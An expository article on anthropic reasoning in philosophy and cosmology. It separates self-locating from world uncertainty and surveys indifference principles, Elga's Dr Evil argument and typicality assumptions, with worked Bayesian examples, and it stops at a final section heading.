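# Anthropic reasoning: indexical uncertainty and uncertainty about objective cosmology

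## What the universe is like, and where in it you are

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from evidence while taking account of the observer who has it. An astronomer who finds stars, carbon and old planets is observing from a place where astronomers could live, and has to allow for that before drawing conclusions about the rest of the universe. The physicist Brandon Carter gave the subject its name in the 1970s with the "anthropic principle". It has since become a problem in cosmology, because some current theories describe a universe so large that many people in it have exactly the same memories and experiences. Anyone who takes such a theory seriously is uncertain both about what the universe as a whole is like and about which of its inhabitants they are.

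Both kinds of ignorance occur in ordinary life. In *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, Milano (2018) illustrates the first, world uncertainty, with a coin that someone is about to toss. Whether it lands heads or tails is a fact about the world that does not depend on who is looking. For the second, Milano imagines a sailor, Tom, whose ship has come through a storm with a detailed digital map of the region and a broken GPS. Tom could know the map by heart and still not know where on it the ship is. This is indexical uncertainty, which many authors call self-locating uncertainty.

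Bayesians represent a person's degrees of belief (credences) as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. They understand well how to treat uncertainty about the coin, but they disagree about whether the same treatment covers uncertainty about Tom's position, and about what to do when a person has both uncertainties at once. The two are hard to separate because people sometimes use what they know about their own position to work out what the world is like, as a cartographer does, and sometimes use a map to work out their position. Milano calls these the cartographer and pathfinder modes of reasoning.

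### What a complete description leaves out

The philosopher John Perry argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that beliefs about one's own place are a distinct kind of belief. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and finally realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped and straightened the sack. "I", like "here" and "now", is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who utters it, where and when. Perry found that replacing "I" with another name for himself would not explain his action. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would send him to his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the same indexical. Beliefs about time work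 the same way. A professor who believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon will get up to go only on coming to believe that it starts now.

David Lewis gave an extreme example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods live in one world and know every fact about it that a third person could state. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know all the facts about the world, they must lack another kind of knowledge, which Lewis called *de se*, "about oneself".

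Haecceitists hold that two worlds can differ solely in which individual plays which part. They can reply that there is a second world, alike in every quality, where the gods have traded mountains, and that perhaps each god is merely unsure which of the two worlds is actual. His ignorance would then be uncertainty about the world, not a new kind of ignorance. Lewis granted the second world for the sake of argument and supposed that the god knows it is not his. Even then, the god does not know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on.

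The example has to be fanciful because, as Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), ordinary people nearly always have some description that they think fits nobody else, and a fact about whoever fits that description would remove their ignorance. Egan and Titelbaum therefore see an advantage in plainer cases, such as two hikers who agree completely about which of them a bear is attacking but act differently, one curling into a ball and the other running for help. Some philosophers still deny that self-locating beliefs form a distinct category. Perry (2022) looks back on his own argument in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* and maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he meant. The fanciful cases matter most for anthropic reasoning, since a large enough universe would contain exact duplicates of the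 kind people don't meet in daily life.

### Worlds, centres and observer-moments

Most of the vocabulary comes from Lewis's remedy. A possible world is a complete way the whole of reality might be, down to every coin toss and thought. Philosophers had commonly treated the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Lewis argued for a finer-grained kind of content, and pointed out that W. V. Quine had come close to it with a story about a cat that wants to be on a roof and fears the jaws of a dog. Some worlds contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws, and we can't class those worlds as hoped for or feared without marking which cat is meant. A possible world with a mark of this sort is called a centred world.

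Quine placed the mark on a point of space and time, Lewis suggested that it could go on an inhabitant, and Egan and Titelbaum use both a time and an individual. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) does the same, defining a centre as a particular observer at a particular time in a particular possible world. The time is needed because one life contains many centres. Lewis's example is an insomniac who lies awake all night in much the same state of mind. He knows the date, the place and the whole course of his night, but at 3:49 a.m. he does not know that it is 3:49 a.m. An observer at a time is also called an observer-moment, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a brief segment of an observer's life. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) uses "observer-instant" instead, on the ground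 that an observer's state is well defined at an instant even though nothing happens in one.

Centres make the distinction between the two uncertainties exact. Dogramaci and colleagues represent every proposition as a set of centres. A qualitative proposition, one that uses no "I", "here" or "now", is true at all the centres of a world or at none of them. For example, if someone sees red, then it is true for everybody in that world that someone sees red. But "I see red" can be true at one centre and false at another in the same world.

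### One table, two factors

Two claims make up the core of the Bayesian theory of evidence, as Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, sets it out. The credences of a rational person obey the laws of probability, and on learning something, and nothing else, that person adopts the credences they previously had conditional on it. The second claim is conditionalization. Bayes' theorem turns it into a calculation. For a theory T and new data D,

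P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D).

Suppose two rival theories each start with a probability of 0.5, and one gives a certain instrument reading a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The overall probability of the reading is 0.5, so once it appears, the first theory's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Indexical beliefs cause a problem for conditionalization, which raises whatever a person learns to certainty and keeps it there. At 11:30 Perry's professor is certain that it is not yet noon, but half an hour later the professor must give up that certainty. One response is to stop computing today's credences from yesterday's. Dogramaci and colleagues instead start from an ur-prior, the probabilities that are reasonable before any evidence, and obtain a person's rational credences at any time by conditionalizing the ur-prior on all the evidence the person has at that time.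 An ur-prior is an idealization that nobody has ever actually held. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, note that these priors leave it open whether there is any life or any thinking agent, and it is hard to make sense of an agent with so little evidence.

A toy theory from Azhar and colleagues shows what such a prior looks like when it covers places as well as worlds. The theory allows two possible universes. U1 has probability 1/3 and contains one observer in a certain state of mind. U2 has probability 2/3 and contains two observers in that same state. Within a day the lone observer in U1 has a heart attack, and so does one of the two in U2. Call the first observer Ada and the other two Ben and Cal, with Cal as the one who stays well. In the table each possible world is a column and each centre is a cell, and the probability of a cell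 is the product of two factors:

P(world and centre) = P(world) × P(centre | world).

| | World U1 | World U2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(world) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First centre | Ada (heart attack): 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | Ben (heart attack): 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| Second centre | none | Cal (stays well): 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |

The theory supplies the 1/3 and the 2/3 in the top row, but the two halves in the right-hand column come from a further assumption, that centres in the same world deserve equal credence if they match one's evidence. Some critics reject this assumption. Each column adds up to the probability of its world, so one can also work upwards from the cells, as Dogramaci and colleagues do when they define a world's probability as the sum of the probabilities of its centres. Isaacs and colleagues mostly work downwards. They give prior probabilities only to qualitative propositions, and an updating rule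 then combines these with a person's self-locating evidence to produce credences about where the person is.

Now suppose the observer feels the chest pain begin. This rules out being Cal, who feels nothing. One way to update is to remove Cal's cell and rescale the others, which gives Ada and Ben 1/2 each. The probability of U2 then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although somebody was going to have a heart attack in either universe. Someone who finds that fall unreasonable can argue that both universes contain an observer with this pain, so the pain cannot favour one universe over the other. On this view, U2 should keep its 2/3, and Cal's share should pass to Ben. Both calculations obey the laws of probability and start from the same table. They differ on whether evidence that rules out a centre should lower the probability of the world that contains it. The central dispute in anthropic reasoning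 is likewise about how P(world) and P(centre | world) interact once evidence arrives.

### Sorting a case

We have to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty before we can combine them. The wording of a question is a poor guide, since "what time is it?" can express either. A better test is to imagine a third-person description of the whole universe that includes every event, body and state of mind but doesn't use "I", "here" or "now". If the description answers the question, the uncertainty is about the world; otherwise, it is indexical.

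The philosopher Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) supplies two cases for testing whether a full description of the world would settle a question. Someone wakes without an alarm and has not yet looked at a clock. She is uncertain about which possible world she is in, though it feels like uncertainty about her place in time. In any one world she wakes only once that morning, so a full description of that world would include the time, say 7:40, and settle the question. Another person could have the same credences about when she would wake, based on the same facts about how long she usually sleeps. A full description would not settle the question for Lewis's insomniac. He is awake at 2:10, 3:49 and 5:00 in much the same state of mind, so he could read everything about his night without learning which of those times is now.

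In Adlam's second case, an experimenter makes two identical copies of a person, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Neither copy has seen a mirror. The complete description might be that the copy on the far left has blue hair, the copy on the far right has green hair, and both have the same thoughts. Each copy can accept all of this and still ask the indexical question "which of them am I?"

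Now suppose that one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, and that the copies do not know which. The copy who wakes with sore eyes is still unsure of her hair colour, but she now has a description that fits only her. She can ask in the third person whether the sore-eyed copy has blue hair or green. The two answers belong to different possible worlds, so her uncertainty has become the ordinary kind, about which possible world is actual.

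Many cases involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the test separates them. Lewis describes an amnesiac lost in a library who has narrowed down his location to two possibilities. He is either on the sixth floor of the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the stacks at Widener, Harvard's library, where the way out is up. He has learned from the books that there is a lost amnesiac in each place, and he knows that he is one of them. He doesn't know whether either man will go up or down, and he may be either man, so there are eight possibilities. A complete third-person description would say which way each man goes but not which man he is, so the eight possibilities fall into four sorts of world with two centres each. If both men go down, the one at Stanford escapes and the one at Widener does not, so the good and bad outcomes occur in the same world. The Sleeping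 Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides how many times a sleeper wakes, also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, as does the table of Ada, Ben and Cal.

### Pure and superficial self-location

Adlam uses these cases to distinguish two kinds of self-locating uncertainty, and the distinction bears on where the numbers in the cells could come from. The uncertainty is superficial when the centres a person is choosing among all belong to different possible worlds, as with the unseen clock, and pure when they all belong to the same world, as with the two heads of dyed hair. Pure cases require candidates whose experience is identical in every respect. If one felt something the others did not, as the sore-eyed copy does, she could identify herself by that feeling, and the question would become one about the world. Adlam adds that a pure case is an idealization, because nobody knows exactly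 which possible world is actual. A realistic case has a range of possible worlds with several candidate centres in each.

In superficial cases, some physical process fixes the answer. The biology of sleep determines when the sleeper wakes, so her credences about the time should follow what she knows about that biology, and they can take their values from ordinary physical probabilities. Adlam finds nothing similar in pure cases. The experimenter's procedure determines that two copies exist and what colour hair each has, but no further process assigns a particular "I" to the left-hand body or the right-hand one. The same holds for Dr Evil, who learns in a well-known thought experiment that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him. A third-person description can't supply the missing probability either, because it can refer to one of the copies only by saying which one it is. "The copy on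 the left is the copy on the left" has probability 1, "the copy on the left is the copy on the right" has probability 0, and no third-person question about which copy is which has an answer in between.

According to Adlam, writers often switch between the superficial and pure kinds of credence without noticing. Her example is Bostrom's argument that credences about which observer one is need no special non-physical facts. He imagined a number of copied brains, one labelled "the bookie", and asked how probable it is that the brain recently in a certain series of states is the one with that label. The question makes physical sense, but it identifies the brain by its history, which works only if just one brain has had that history. The possible answers then lie in different worlds, so Bostrom had explained only the superficial kind of credence.

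Adlam concludes that physics and evidence may oblige a person to give a certain credence to each possible world, but that nothing obliges the person to divide that credence among the world's centres in any particular way. She also distrusts the intuition that some division must be right. Nearly every case of self-location in daily life is superficial, so people formed their intuitions on cases where there is a process to track.

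Removing the physical process removes one source of probabilities, but further argument is needed to show that nothing else constrains them. Azhar and colleagues agree that a cosmological theory gives no information about which of several identical observers a person is, but they recommend treating all of them alike. Both sides therefore accept that physics does not constrain the second factor. They disagree about whether a principle of reasoning can.

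### Why a multiverse is one world

Cosmologists use "universe" in several senses, which can obscure which kind of uncertainty a person has. In a multiverse theory, each of many regions is called a universe, and the constants of nature often differ between them. A possible world is a way for the whole of reality to be, so all the regions of a multiverse together make up one possible world. Adlam adopts this usage because physicists usually take the universes of a multiverse to share a common cause or to be capable of causal contact. Azhar and colleagues go further and let a single complete description cover a universe even if parts of it have no connection with each other. Only one possible world is actual, so if each region were its own possible world, we could not even state the hypothesis that many regions exist.

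"Is there one universe or many?" and "Which universe am I in?" are different kinds of question, as a toy model from Isaacs and colleagues illustrates. In the model, there is either a single universe with the label "Universe One" on its outside, or two universes, labeled "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Nobody inside a universe can see its label. Uncertainty about whether there is one universe or two is world uncertainty, since a full description of reality would settle it. But suppose there are two, and Roger lives in Universe One. Roger could not learn which label is on his universe from a full description of both universes, labels included.

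Roger can call his universe "alpha", and the name does in fact refer to Universe One, but he cannot tell that it does. So even if he knows that the objective chance of Universe One containing life is some small fraction, 1/n, he cannot simply use 1/n as his prior probability that alpha contains life.

### Third-person and first-person probability

A probabilistic theory of the whole universe gives a probability to each complete state the universe could be in. Azhar and colleagues, following the physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle, call these third-person probabilities. The probabilities of 1/3 for U1 and 2/3 for U2 are examples. A first-person probability is the probability, given a theory, that I will observe something, such as a certain reading on my instrument tomorrow.

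Scientists test theories with first-person probabilities. In Bayes' theorem, P(D | T) has to be the probability that the theory gives to the data, and the data are what we observe. Someone outside the universe who could see all of it could compare what exists directly with the third-person probabilities, but physicists are among the objects whose existence the theory predicts. The laws describe observers, like stars, as things that form as the universe evolves, and they don't identify any observer as me. If the theory predicts many observers with exactly my memories and beliefs, it doesn't specify which one I am.

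Azhar and colleagues give an example from string theory, in which different regions of a very large universe may have different vacuum states, each with its own low-energy physics. Many of these vacua might be consistent with every measurement so far but lead to different results for the next one. The theory's prediction for that measurement then depends on how likely we are to live in each kind of region, and a third-person description of the universe, however detailed, does not give that probability.

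The gap appears in the table as well. What is the probability that an observer in the shared state of mind will have a heart attack within a day? Azhar and colleagues answer with a rule: imagine a very long list of universes that the theory would generate, and treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers on the list who are in your state of mind. In the toy theory that gives

(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5.

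The numerator counts the observers who fall ill, and the denominator counts all who match. Under this rule the probability of living in U2 is 4/5, above its third-person value of 2/3, because U2 has more matching observers. Azhar and colleagues also report a rival suggestion that gives each universe its third-person probability as long as it contains at least one matching observer. If Ben and Cal split U2's probability equally, the probability of a heart attack is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Two physicists who accept the same theory and agree on all its third-person probabilities could therefore give the same patient different odds.

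## Dividing belief among the places you could be in one universe

If we learned that U2, the universe containing Ben and Cal, is the actual one, anyone in their shared state of mind would still have to divide their credence between being Ben and being Cal. The table gave each of them half, as the principle of within-world indifference requires. Dogramaci and colleagues distinguish two forms of this principle. In the weak form, a person should give equal credence to any two centres in the same world that match in their evidence. In the strong form, the ur-prior gives the same probability to any two centres in the same world, whether or not they match.

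Suppose a world with prior probability 1/2 contains four people, two who see red and two who see blue. The strong form gives each of them 1/8. The weak form requires equality only within each pair, so it allows 0.2 for each person who sees red and 0.05 for each who sees blue. Now suppose the other half of the prior goes to a world of four people who all see red, and you see red yourself. Under the strong form, this leaves 0.25 on the first world and 0.5 on the second before renormalizing, so the first world's probability falls to 1/3. Under the uneven prior, it leaves 0.4 and 0.5, so the first world's probability falls to 4/9. The strong form therefore constrains your beliefs about which world is actual, by ruling out biases in the ur-prior that the weak form allows, such as a bias against centres whose experience deceives them.

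Neither form compares centres in different worlds. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga defends the weak form and calls the cross-world version absurd. That version would require you to consider yourself just as likely to be a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to be the person you take yourself to be.

The definition of "match" also needs some care. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, imagines a thousand copies of a student, each in a coloured cell. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow back to green, in steps too small to see. If neighbouring cells match, and matching centres deserve equal credence, a student looking at green walls should think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one. Weatherson thinks this can be fixed by saying that two centres match only if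 they are indistinguishable from exactly the same centres. Neighbouring cells then no longer match.

### Dr Evil and the sleeping duplicate

In Elga's example, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of Dr Evil and put him in a replica of the base, where he has exactly the same experiences and is reading the same letter. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga thinks the reader of the letter should have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

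Dr Evil can't use his memories of an evil childhood to rule out being the duplicate, since the duplicate has them too. Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car, who knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When O'Leary wakes, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he can't infer that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

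So far this shows only that Dr Evil should be unsure. To get exactly one half, Elga uses a plainer case. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which the researchers toss during the night and which affects nothing. Al now has four centres to consider: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about his credences on waking:

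P(heads) = 0.1

P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1

P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1

The top line holds because Al knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss. The middle line holds because the toss has no bearing on who he is. If we also accept the bottom line, the credences follow by algebra. By the middle and bottom lines, HA is the same fraction of HA + TA as it is of HA + TD, so TA and TD are equal. Tails has 0.9 in total, so they are 0.45 each. HA must be 0.05 to be a tenth of HA + TA, and the remaining 0.05 goes to HD. Al's credence that he is Al is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

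The bottom line is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with another case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only one person wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either HA or TD is true, which is the information in the bottom line. Elga argues that this person has the same evidence about the coin as he had the night before, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.

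Elga extends the result to any pair of matching centres by applying the same reasoning to a person's credences conditional on being one of the two. He admits some discomfort with the consequences. Dr Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each due to be tortured if it surrenders. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and the fate of the Earth would depend on which side made more brains.

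### The charge of circularity

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept indifference as a reasonable default but argue that Elga's proof of it is circular. In their view the man who wakes in Coma has both lost and gained information relevant to the coin. The night before he was sure he was Al, and now he is not. He has also learned that his identity and the toss go together, so whatever he thinks about one affects what he should think about the other. Let *a* be the credence he would give to being Al before learning that only one person woke. Bayes' theorem then gives

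P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

With *a* = 0.5 this is 0.1, as Elga says. With *a* = 0.9 it is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and the man who wakes should think heads as likely as tails. The answer is 0.1 only when *a* is one half, so the conclusion holds only for someone who was already indifferent. Any other value of *a* is equally consistent with the laws of probability.

The algebra is right, but Elga also offers a reason for the 10% that doesn't mention indifference. If Al could trust his memories in Coma, he would wake up relieved to have escaped, and he could foresee the night before that whoever woke would feel the same relief, however the coin landed. Someone with *a* = 0.9 is in a milder version of this position, because he can foresee that whoever wakes will have credence 0.5 in heads, though he knows the coin has only a 10% chance of landing that way. That is odd,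 but it is a mistake only if the evidence on waking is that *somebody* woke in this state, which was certain to happen. A man who leans towards being Al will reply that his evidence is that *he* woke, and that in his view heads made this more likely. Elga's argument therefore rests on a disputed view about what the evidence is.

Adlam objects to the same step for a different reason. In Coma, the two remaining centres belong to different worlds, so the uncertainty is superficial and the coin's chance determines the credences. In the case where both men wake, part of the uncertainty is pure. Adlam denies that a conditional credence in this case has to equal the credence a person would have in Coma. Her reason is that nothing constrains pure credences, so the objection will not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept her main thesis.

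### Ignorance without a number

Weatherson also objects more generally that indifference confuses risk with uncertainty, a distinction that comes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same definite probability, so the outcome is risky. Nobody has that kind of reason to give a European war a definite probability, so that outcome is uncertain. Weatherson thinks "I am Al" is uncertain in the same way, and that ignorance alone can't justify giving it a probability of exactly 0.5.

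Weatherson's alternative is to represent a person's state of belief by a set of probability functions. Al might then have a range, say 0.2 to 0.8, for being Al and the same range for being the duplicate. This respects the symmetry that makes indifference attractive without assigning either possibility one half. It also changes the verdict on Coma, since putting the two ends of the range into the formula above gives credences in heads of about 0.03 and 0.31. The coin was merely risky, but it becomes uncertain because it is now linked to something uncertain. Weatherson compares this to a gambler who rolls a die to choose among six horses. His friend gives each face of the die 1/6 until she hears that he has won. She then knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won the race, and she knows nothing about horses.

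Weatherson also argues that indifference fails when there are infinitely many duplicates. In his example, Dr Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg. Indifference gives every number probability zero, although Morgan certainly has some number. On her right leg he writes how many times he has wiped her memory, which also has infinitely many possible values. If she learned that the left number was 57, she would be sure that the right number was larger, since only 58 of its possible values are not larger than 57. If she instead learned that the right number was 68, she would be sure that the left number was larger. The same would happen with any numbers, so before looking she can predict what she would believe after checking either leg, and the two predictions conflict.

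The mere possibility of infinitely many copies causes similar trouble. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again for both, continuing this way until he rolls a 6. Each captive has a 1 in 6 chance of torture. Yet the total number of captives must be 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and for every such total more than half are tortured. Morgan and Odysseus can avoid contradiction by giving up the rule that if you would assign a claim the same probability whatever the answer to some question, you should assign it that probability already. Weatherson finds this rule more plausible than indifference. Neither case applies to Ben and Cal, because both need a population with no upper limit.

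The argument about risk does apply to Ben and Cal, and here Weatherson's difficulty is practical. Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out that "we do not know" is an available answer to almost any question, but that someone with a tornado approaching still has to choose which way to run. Scientists also need a more definite answer. If the credence in being Ben can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so can the probability of a heart attack under U2, and few observations would count against the theory.

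### Testing a theory together with an assumption about location

A physicist who wants definite predictions but doubts that indifference is compulsory can make the division of credence an explicit assumption and test it. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, propose exactly this. Suppose that copies of all our data exist at N places in the universe. A *xerographic distribution* (the name comes from photocopying) gives each place A a probability ξ_A that we are the copy there. Combined with the theory's third-person probabilities, it yields a first-person prediction:

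P(we observe q) = sum over A of ξ_A × P(q happens at A).

For Ben and Cal, the uniform distribution gives a heart attack probability 1/2, while a distribution with 0.9 on Cal gives it probability 0.1, with the same physics in both cases. According to Srednicki and Hartle, observations test a theory T together with a distribution ξ, a pair they call a framework. They assign independent priors to theories and distributions, then update each pair on the data. They treat the uniform distribution as one candidate among others and think no element of a framework should start with probability one. If the day passes without a heart attack, the probability of the distribution that favoured Cal rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

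Srednicki and Hartle's main example is a universe that passes through N cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Suppose there are ten cycles with one observer in each, and we see red. One theory says that all ten cycles are red, and the other says that only two are. Srednicki and Hartle consider two assumptions, that we are typical of all observers or that we are typical only of observers with our data, the ones who see red. Combining each theory with each assumption gives four frameworks. With a prior of 1/4 for each, the results are as follows.

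| Theory | We are typical of | P(we see red) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten red | all observers | 1 | 0.3125 |
| All ten red | those who see red | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Two red | all observers | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
| Two red | those who see red | 1 | 0.3125 |

The all-red theory ends with a probability of 0.625. If we had allowed only the assumption that we are typical of all observers, its probability would have risen to 5/6.

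The bottom row worries Azhar and colleagues. If we assume that we are in a red cycle, a theory with two red cycles predicts red as well as the all-red theory does, and so would a theory with one red cycle in a billion. In a very large universe, a huge range of theories predict that our data occur somewhere. If we can assume that we are wherever they occur, all those theories fit whatever we see, and empirical science becomes essentially impossible. Azhar and colleagues give the example of a million people who each toss a fair coin twenty times. Someone will probably get twenty heads, but nobody expects to be that person. Similarly, experimenters don't save a theory from a very improbable measurement by supposing that their laboratory is one of the rare unlucky ones. Azhar and colleagues would apply indifference to observers who share our state of mind *before* we look. All ten cycles then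 contain such observers, and the two-red theory gives red a probability of 0.2.

Srednicki and Hartle have a partial answer. They agree that laboratory work assumes typicality, and they note that when all the copies of an experiment are physically alike, no evident variable marks one copy as special. Their own non-uniform distribution is for a case where the candidates differ physically, as ordinary observers differ from Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived observers with false memories, created by random fluctuations. A low prior for contrived distributions would also make it much harder to save a theory by adjusting the distribution, but their scheme doesn't specify how low the prior must be. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016), which discusses the proposal, describes a failed prediction as allowing us to change any one part of the framework, so we would never have to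 reject the theory. Nor can we rely on likelihoods to favour a uniform distribution, since *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) reports that when both theory and distribution vary, the assumption that we are typical doesn't always score highest. The priors over distributions need some constraint from outside the data, and indifference is the simplest one available.

### The selection fallacy and the five clones

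Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, had already argued that treating ourselves as a random sample is an error, which they call the *selection fallacy*. They imagine a theory that predicts intelligent beings on Jupiter who greatly outnumber humans. With H humans and J Jovians, someone who assumes we are typical would say we had only an H/(H + J) chance of being human, and would multiply the theory's likelihood by that factor. If there are 99 Jovians to each human, the likelihood falls by a factor of 100 before anyone has looked at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki say this would be right if someone had drawn one intelligent being at random from the solar system and found a human, but people on Earth only noticed that they exist. They add that, since they are both human, the same reasoning would wrongly square the factor, as though each of them had been a separate draw.

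One reply objects to the likelihoods they use instead, which depend on whether our data exist at least once. Page (2007) argues in *Typicality Defended* that a theory's likelihoods for all possible observations must add up to one. In the two-red universe, someone certainly sees red and someone certainly sees blue, so those likelihoods add up to two.

Azhar and colleagues answer the charge of a selection fallacy with a thought experiment. Scientists make five identical clones of a sleeping subject, who does not survive, and put them in identical rooms. Each clone has a *creation number* from 1 to 5, for the order in which the scientists made them, and a *randomized number* from 1 to 5, which the scientists assign by choosing fairly at random among the 120 possible orderings. The clones know neither number. Because a random process fixed only the randomized numbers, the charge seems to imply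 that a clone may assign a probability of 1/5 to each possible value only for his randomized number.

Now offer each clone a bet on each number that pays $10 for a right guess and costs $1 for a wrong one. If all five guess "5", one of them wins and four lose, whichever number they are betting on. Then clone each of the five again and repeat, a hundred times in all, which produces 5^100 clones, about 8 × 10^69. Each possible sequence of a hundred creation numbers belongs to exactly one clone, and so does each possible sequence of randomized numbers. Counting sequences gives the fraction of clones who have guessed right exactly n times:

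F(n) = [100! / (n! (100 − n)!)] × (1/5)^n × (4/5)^(100 − n).

A clone with n right guesses has won 10n dollars and lost 100 − n. Nine right guesses leave him a dollar down, and ten leave him ten dollars up. On average, a clone guesses right twenty times and makes $120. Adding F(n) from n = 10 to n = 100 shows that 99.77% of the clones make a profit, and the figure is the same for both numbers. Azhar and colleagues add that if the scientists labelled the two sequences X and Y without saying which was which, the clones could not work it out, even by pooling all their records.

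The experiment makes it hard to maintain that probabilities apply only where something has made a random selection, but it doesn't quite make the two numbers equivalent for a clone deciding what to believe beforehand. Suppose a clone has an unexplained hunch that he is in room 1, and gives that room a credence of 0.6 and each other room 0.1. The random assignment makes each randomized number equally likely in every room, so his credence in each of those numbers is 1/5 however he divides his credence among the rooms. His credence in creation number 1, which the random assignment doesn't constrain, is 0.6.

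The hunch does badly in the long run, though. Someone who had it every time would expect about sixty right guesses in a hundred from betting on 1, while nearly all the clones would get about twenty. This is good evidence against the hunch if we want a rule that works for most of the clones, but Adlam asks why we should want that. To say that a way of assigning credences leads to true beliefs, we first have to say for which observers, and once we choose to count every clone equally, the answer of 1/5 follows. She makes the same objection to betting arguments for indifference.

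### Bertrand's paradox

Adlam uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against a defence of indifference that doesn't rely on its success, namely that any rational person must accept it in advance of experience. The paradox is that the ordinary principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over possible outcomes, gives different results depending on how we divide up the outcomes. In Buffon's needle experiment, for example, someone drops a needle on a wooden floor, with boards as wide as the needle is long, and asks how likely it is to cross a crack between them. If we treat all angles as equally likely, the probability is 2/π, about 0.64. If we instead treat all distances that the needle could span across the boards as equally likely, it is 0.5.

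According to Adlam, the physical process determines which division is right. People usually drop needles without regard to angle, so assigning equal probability to equal ranges of angle gives the correct prediction. If they aimed at the cracks, some other division would. The ordinary principle of indifference is therefore a rule of thumb for guessing the symmetries of a process, and experiment can check the guess. In pure self-location, no process puts "me" in one body or another, so there are no symmetries to guess.

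In Adlam's example of a rival division, experimenters feed five copies of a person for a year in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. If the copies' masses end up in the same proportions, dividing belief by mass gives the heaviest copy 10/18, or about 0.56, while dividing it equally among observers gives each copy 1/5. The philosopher David Builes defends indifference on the ground that it includes its own rule for dividing belief, one share for each centre. Adlam answers that we could equally adopt a rule that every die has six equally likely faces, and loaded dice would still refute it. Builes also argues that the usual reasons for favouring one possibility over another are absent between matching centres. Adlam thinks this counts against him. In ordinary cases there could be reasons to favour one outcome, and they happen to balance, whereas here no such reason could exist, and she sees no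 ground for responding to the two situations in the same way.

The mass example is the weaker part of the case, because the question of which of five people I am has five answers, and someone who preferred to divide by mass would need a reason to think that mass matters. The needle is different, because angle and distance both describe the thing we are uncertain about. Time supplies a better rival division. Suppose O'Leary's 1:00 awakening lasts ten minutes and his 2:00 awakening twenty, and he spends both in the same unchanging daze. If each awakening gets an equal share, the probability that this is the later one is 1/2. If each minute gets an equal share, it is 2/3. Both divisions treat matching things alike, so weak indifference is compatible with both until we decide how long an observer-moment is, and nothing in O'Leary's evidence settles that.

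Duplicates who exist side by side for the same length of time raise no such problem, and equal credence is then the only exact division that singles nobody out. Adlam can grant this and still deny that singling somebody out is irrational. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues more generally that adding a principle to force a division amounts to postulating the answer, and that a constraint on credences has authority only if it helps achieve some stated epistemic goal. On that view, a person in U2 may give any credence to being Ben, so the probability of a heart attack given U2 may also take any value. Adlam accepts this consequence and warns against resting serious scientific conclusions on such credences.

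## Stating the evidence: "someone sees this" or "I see this"

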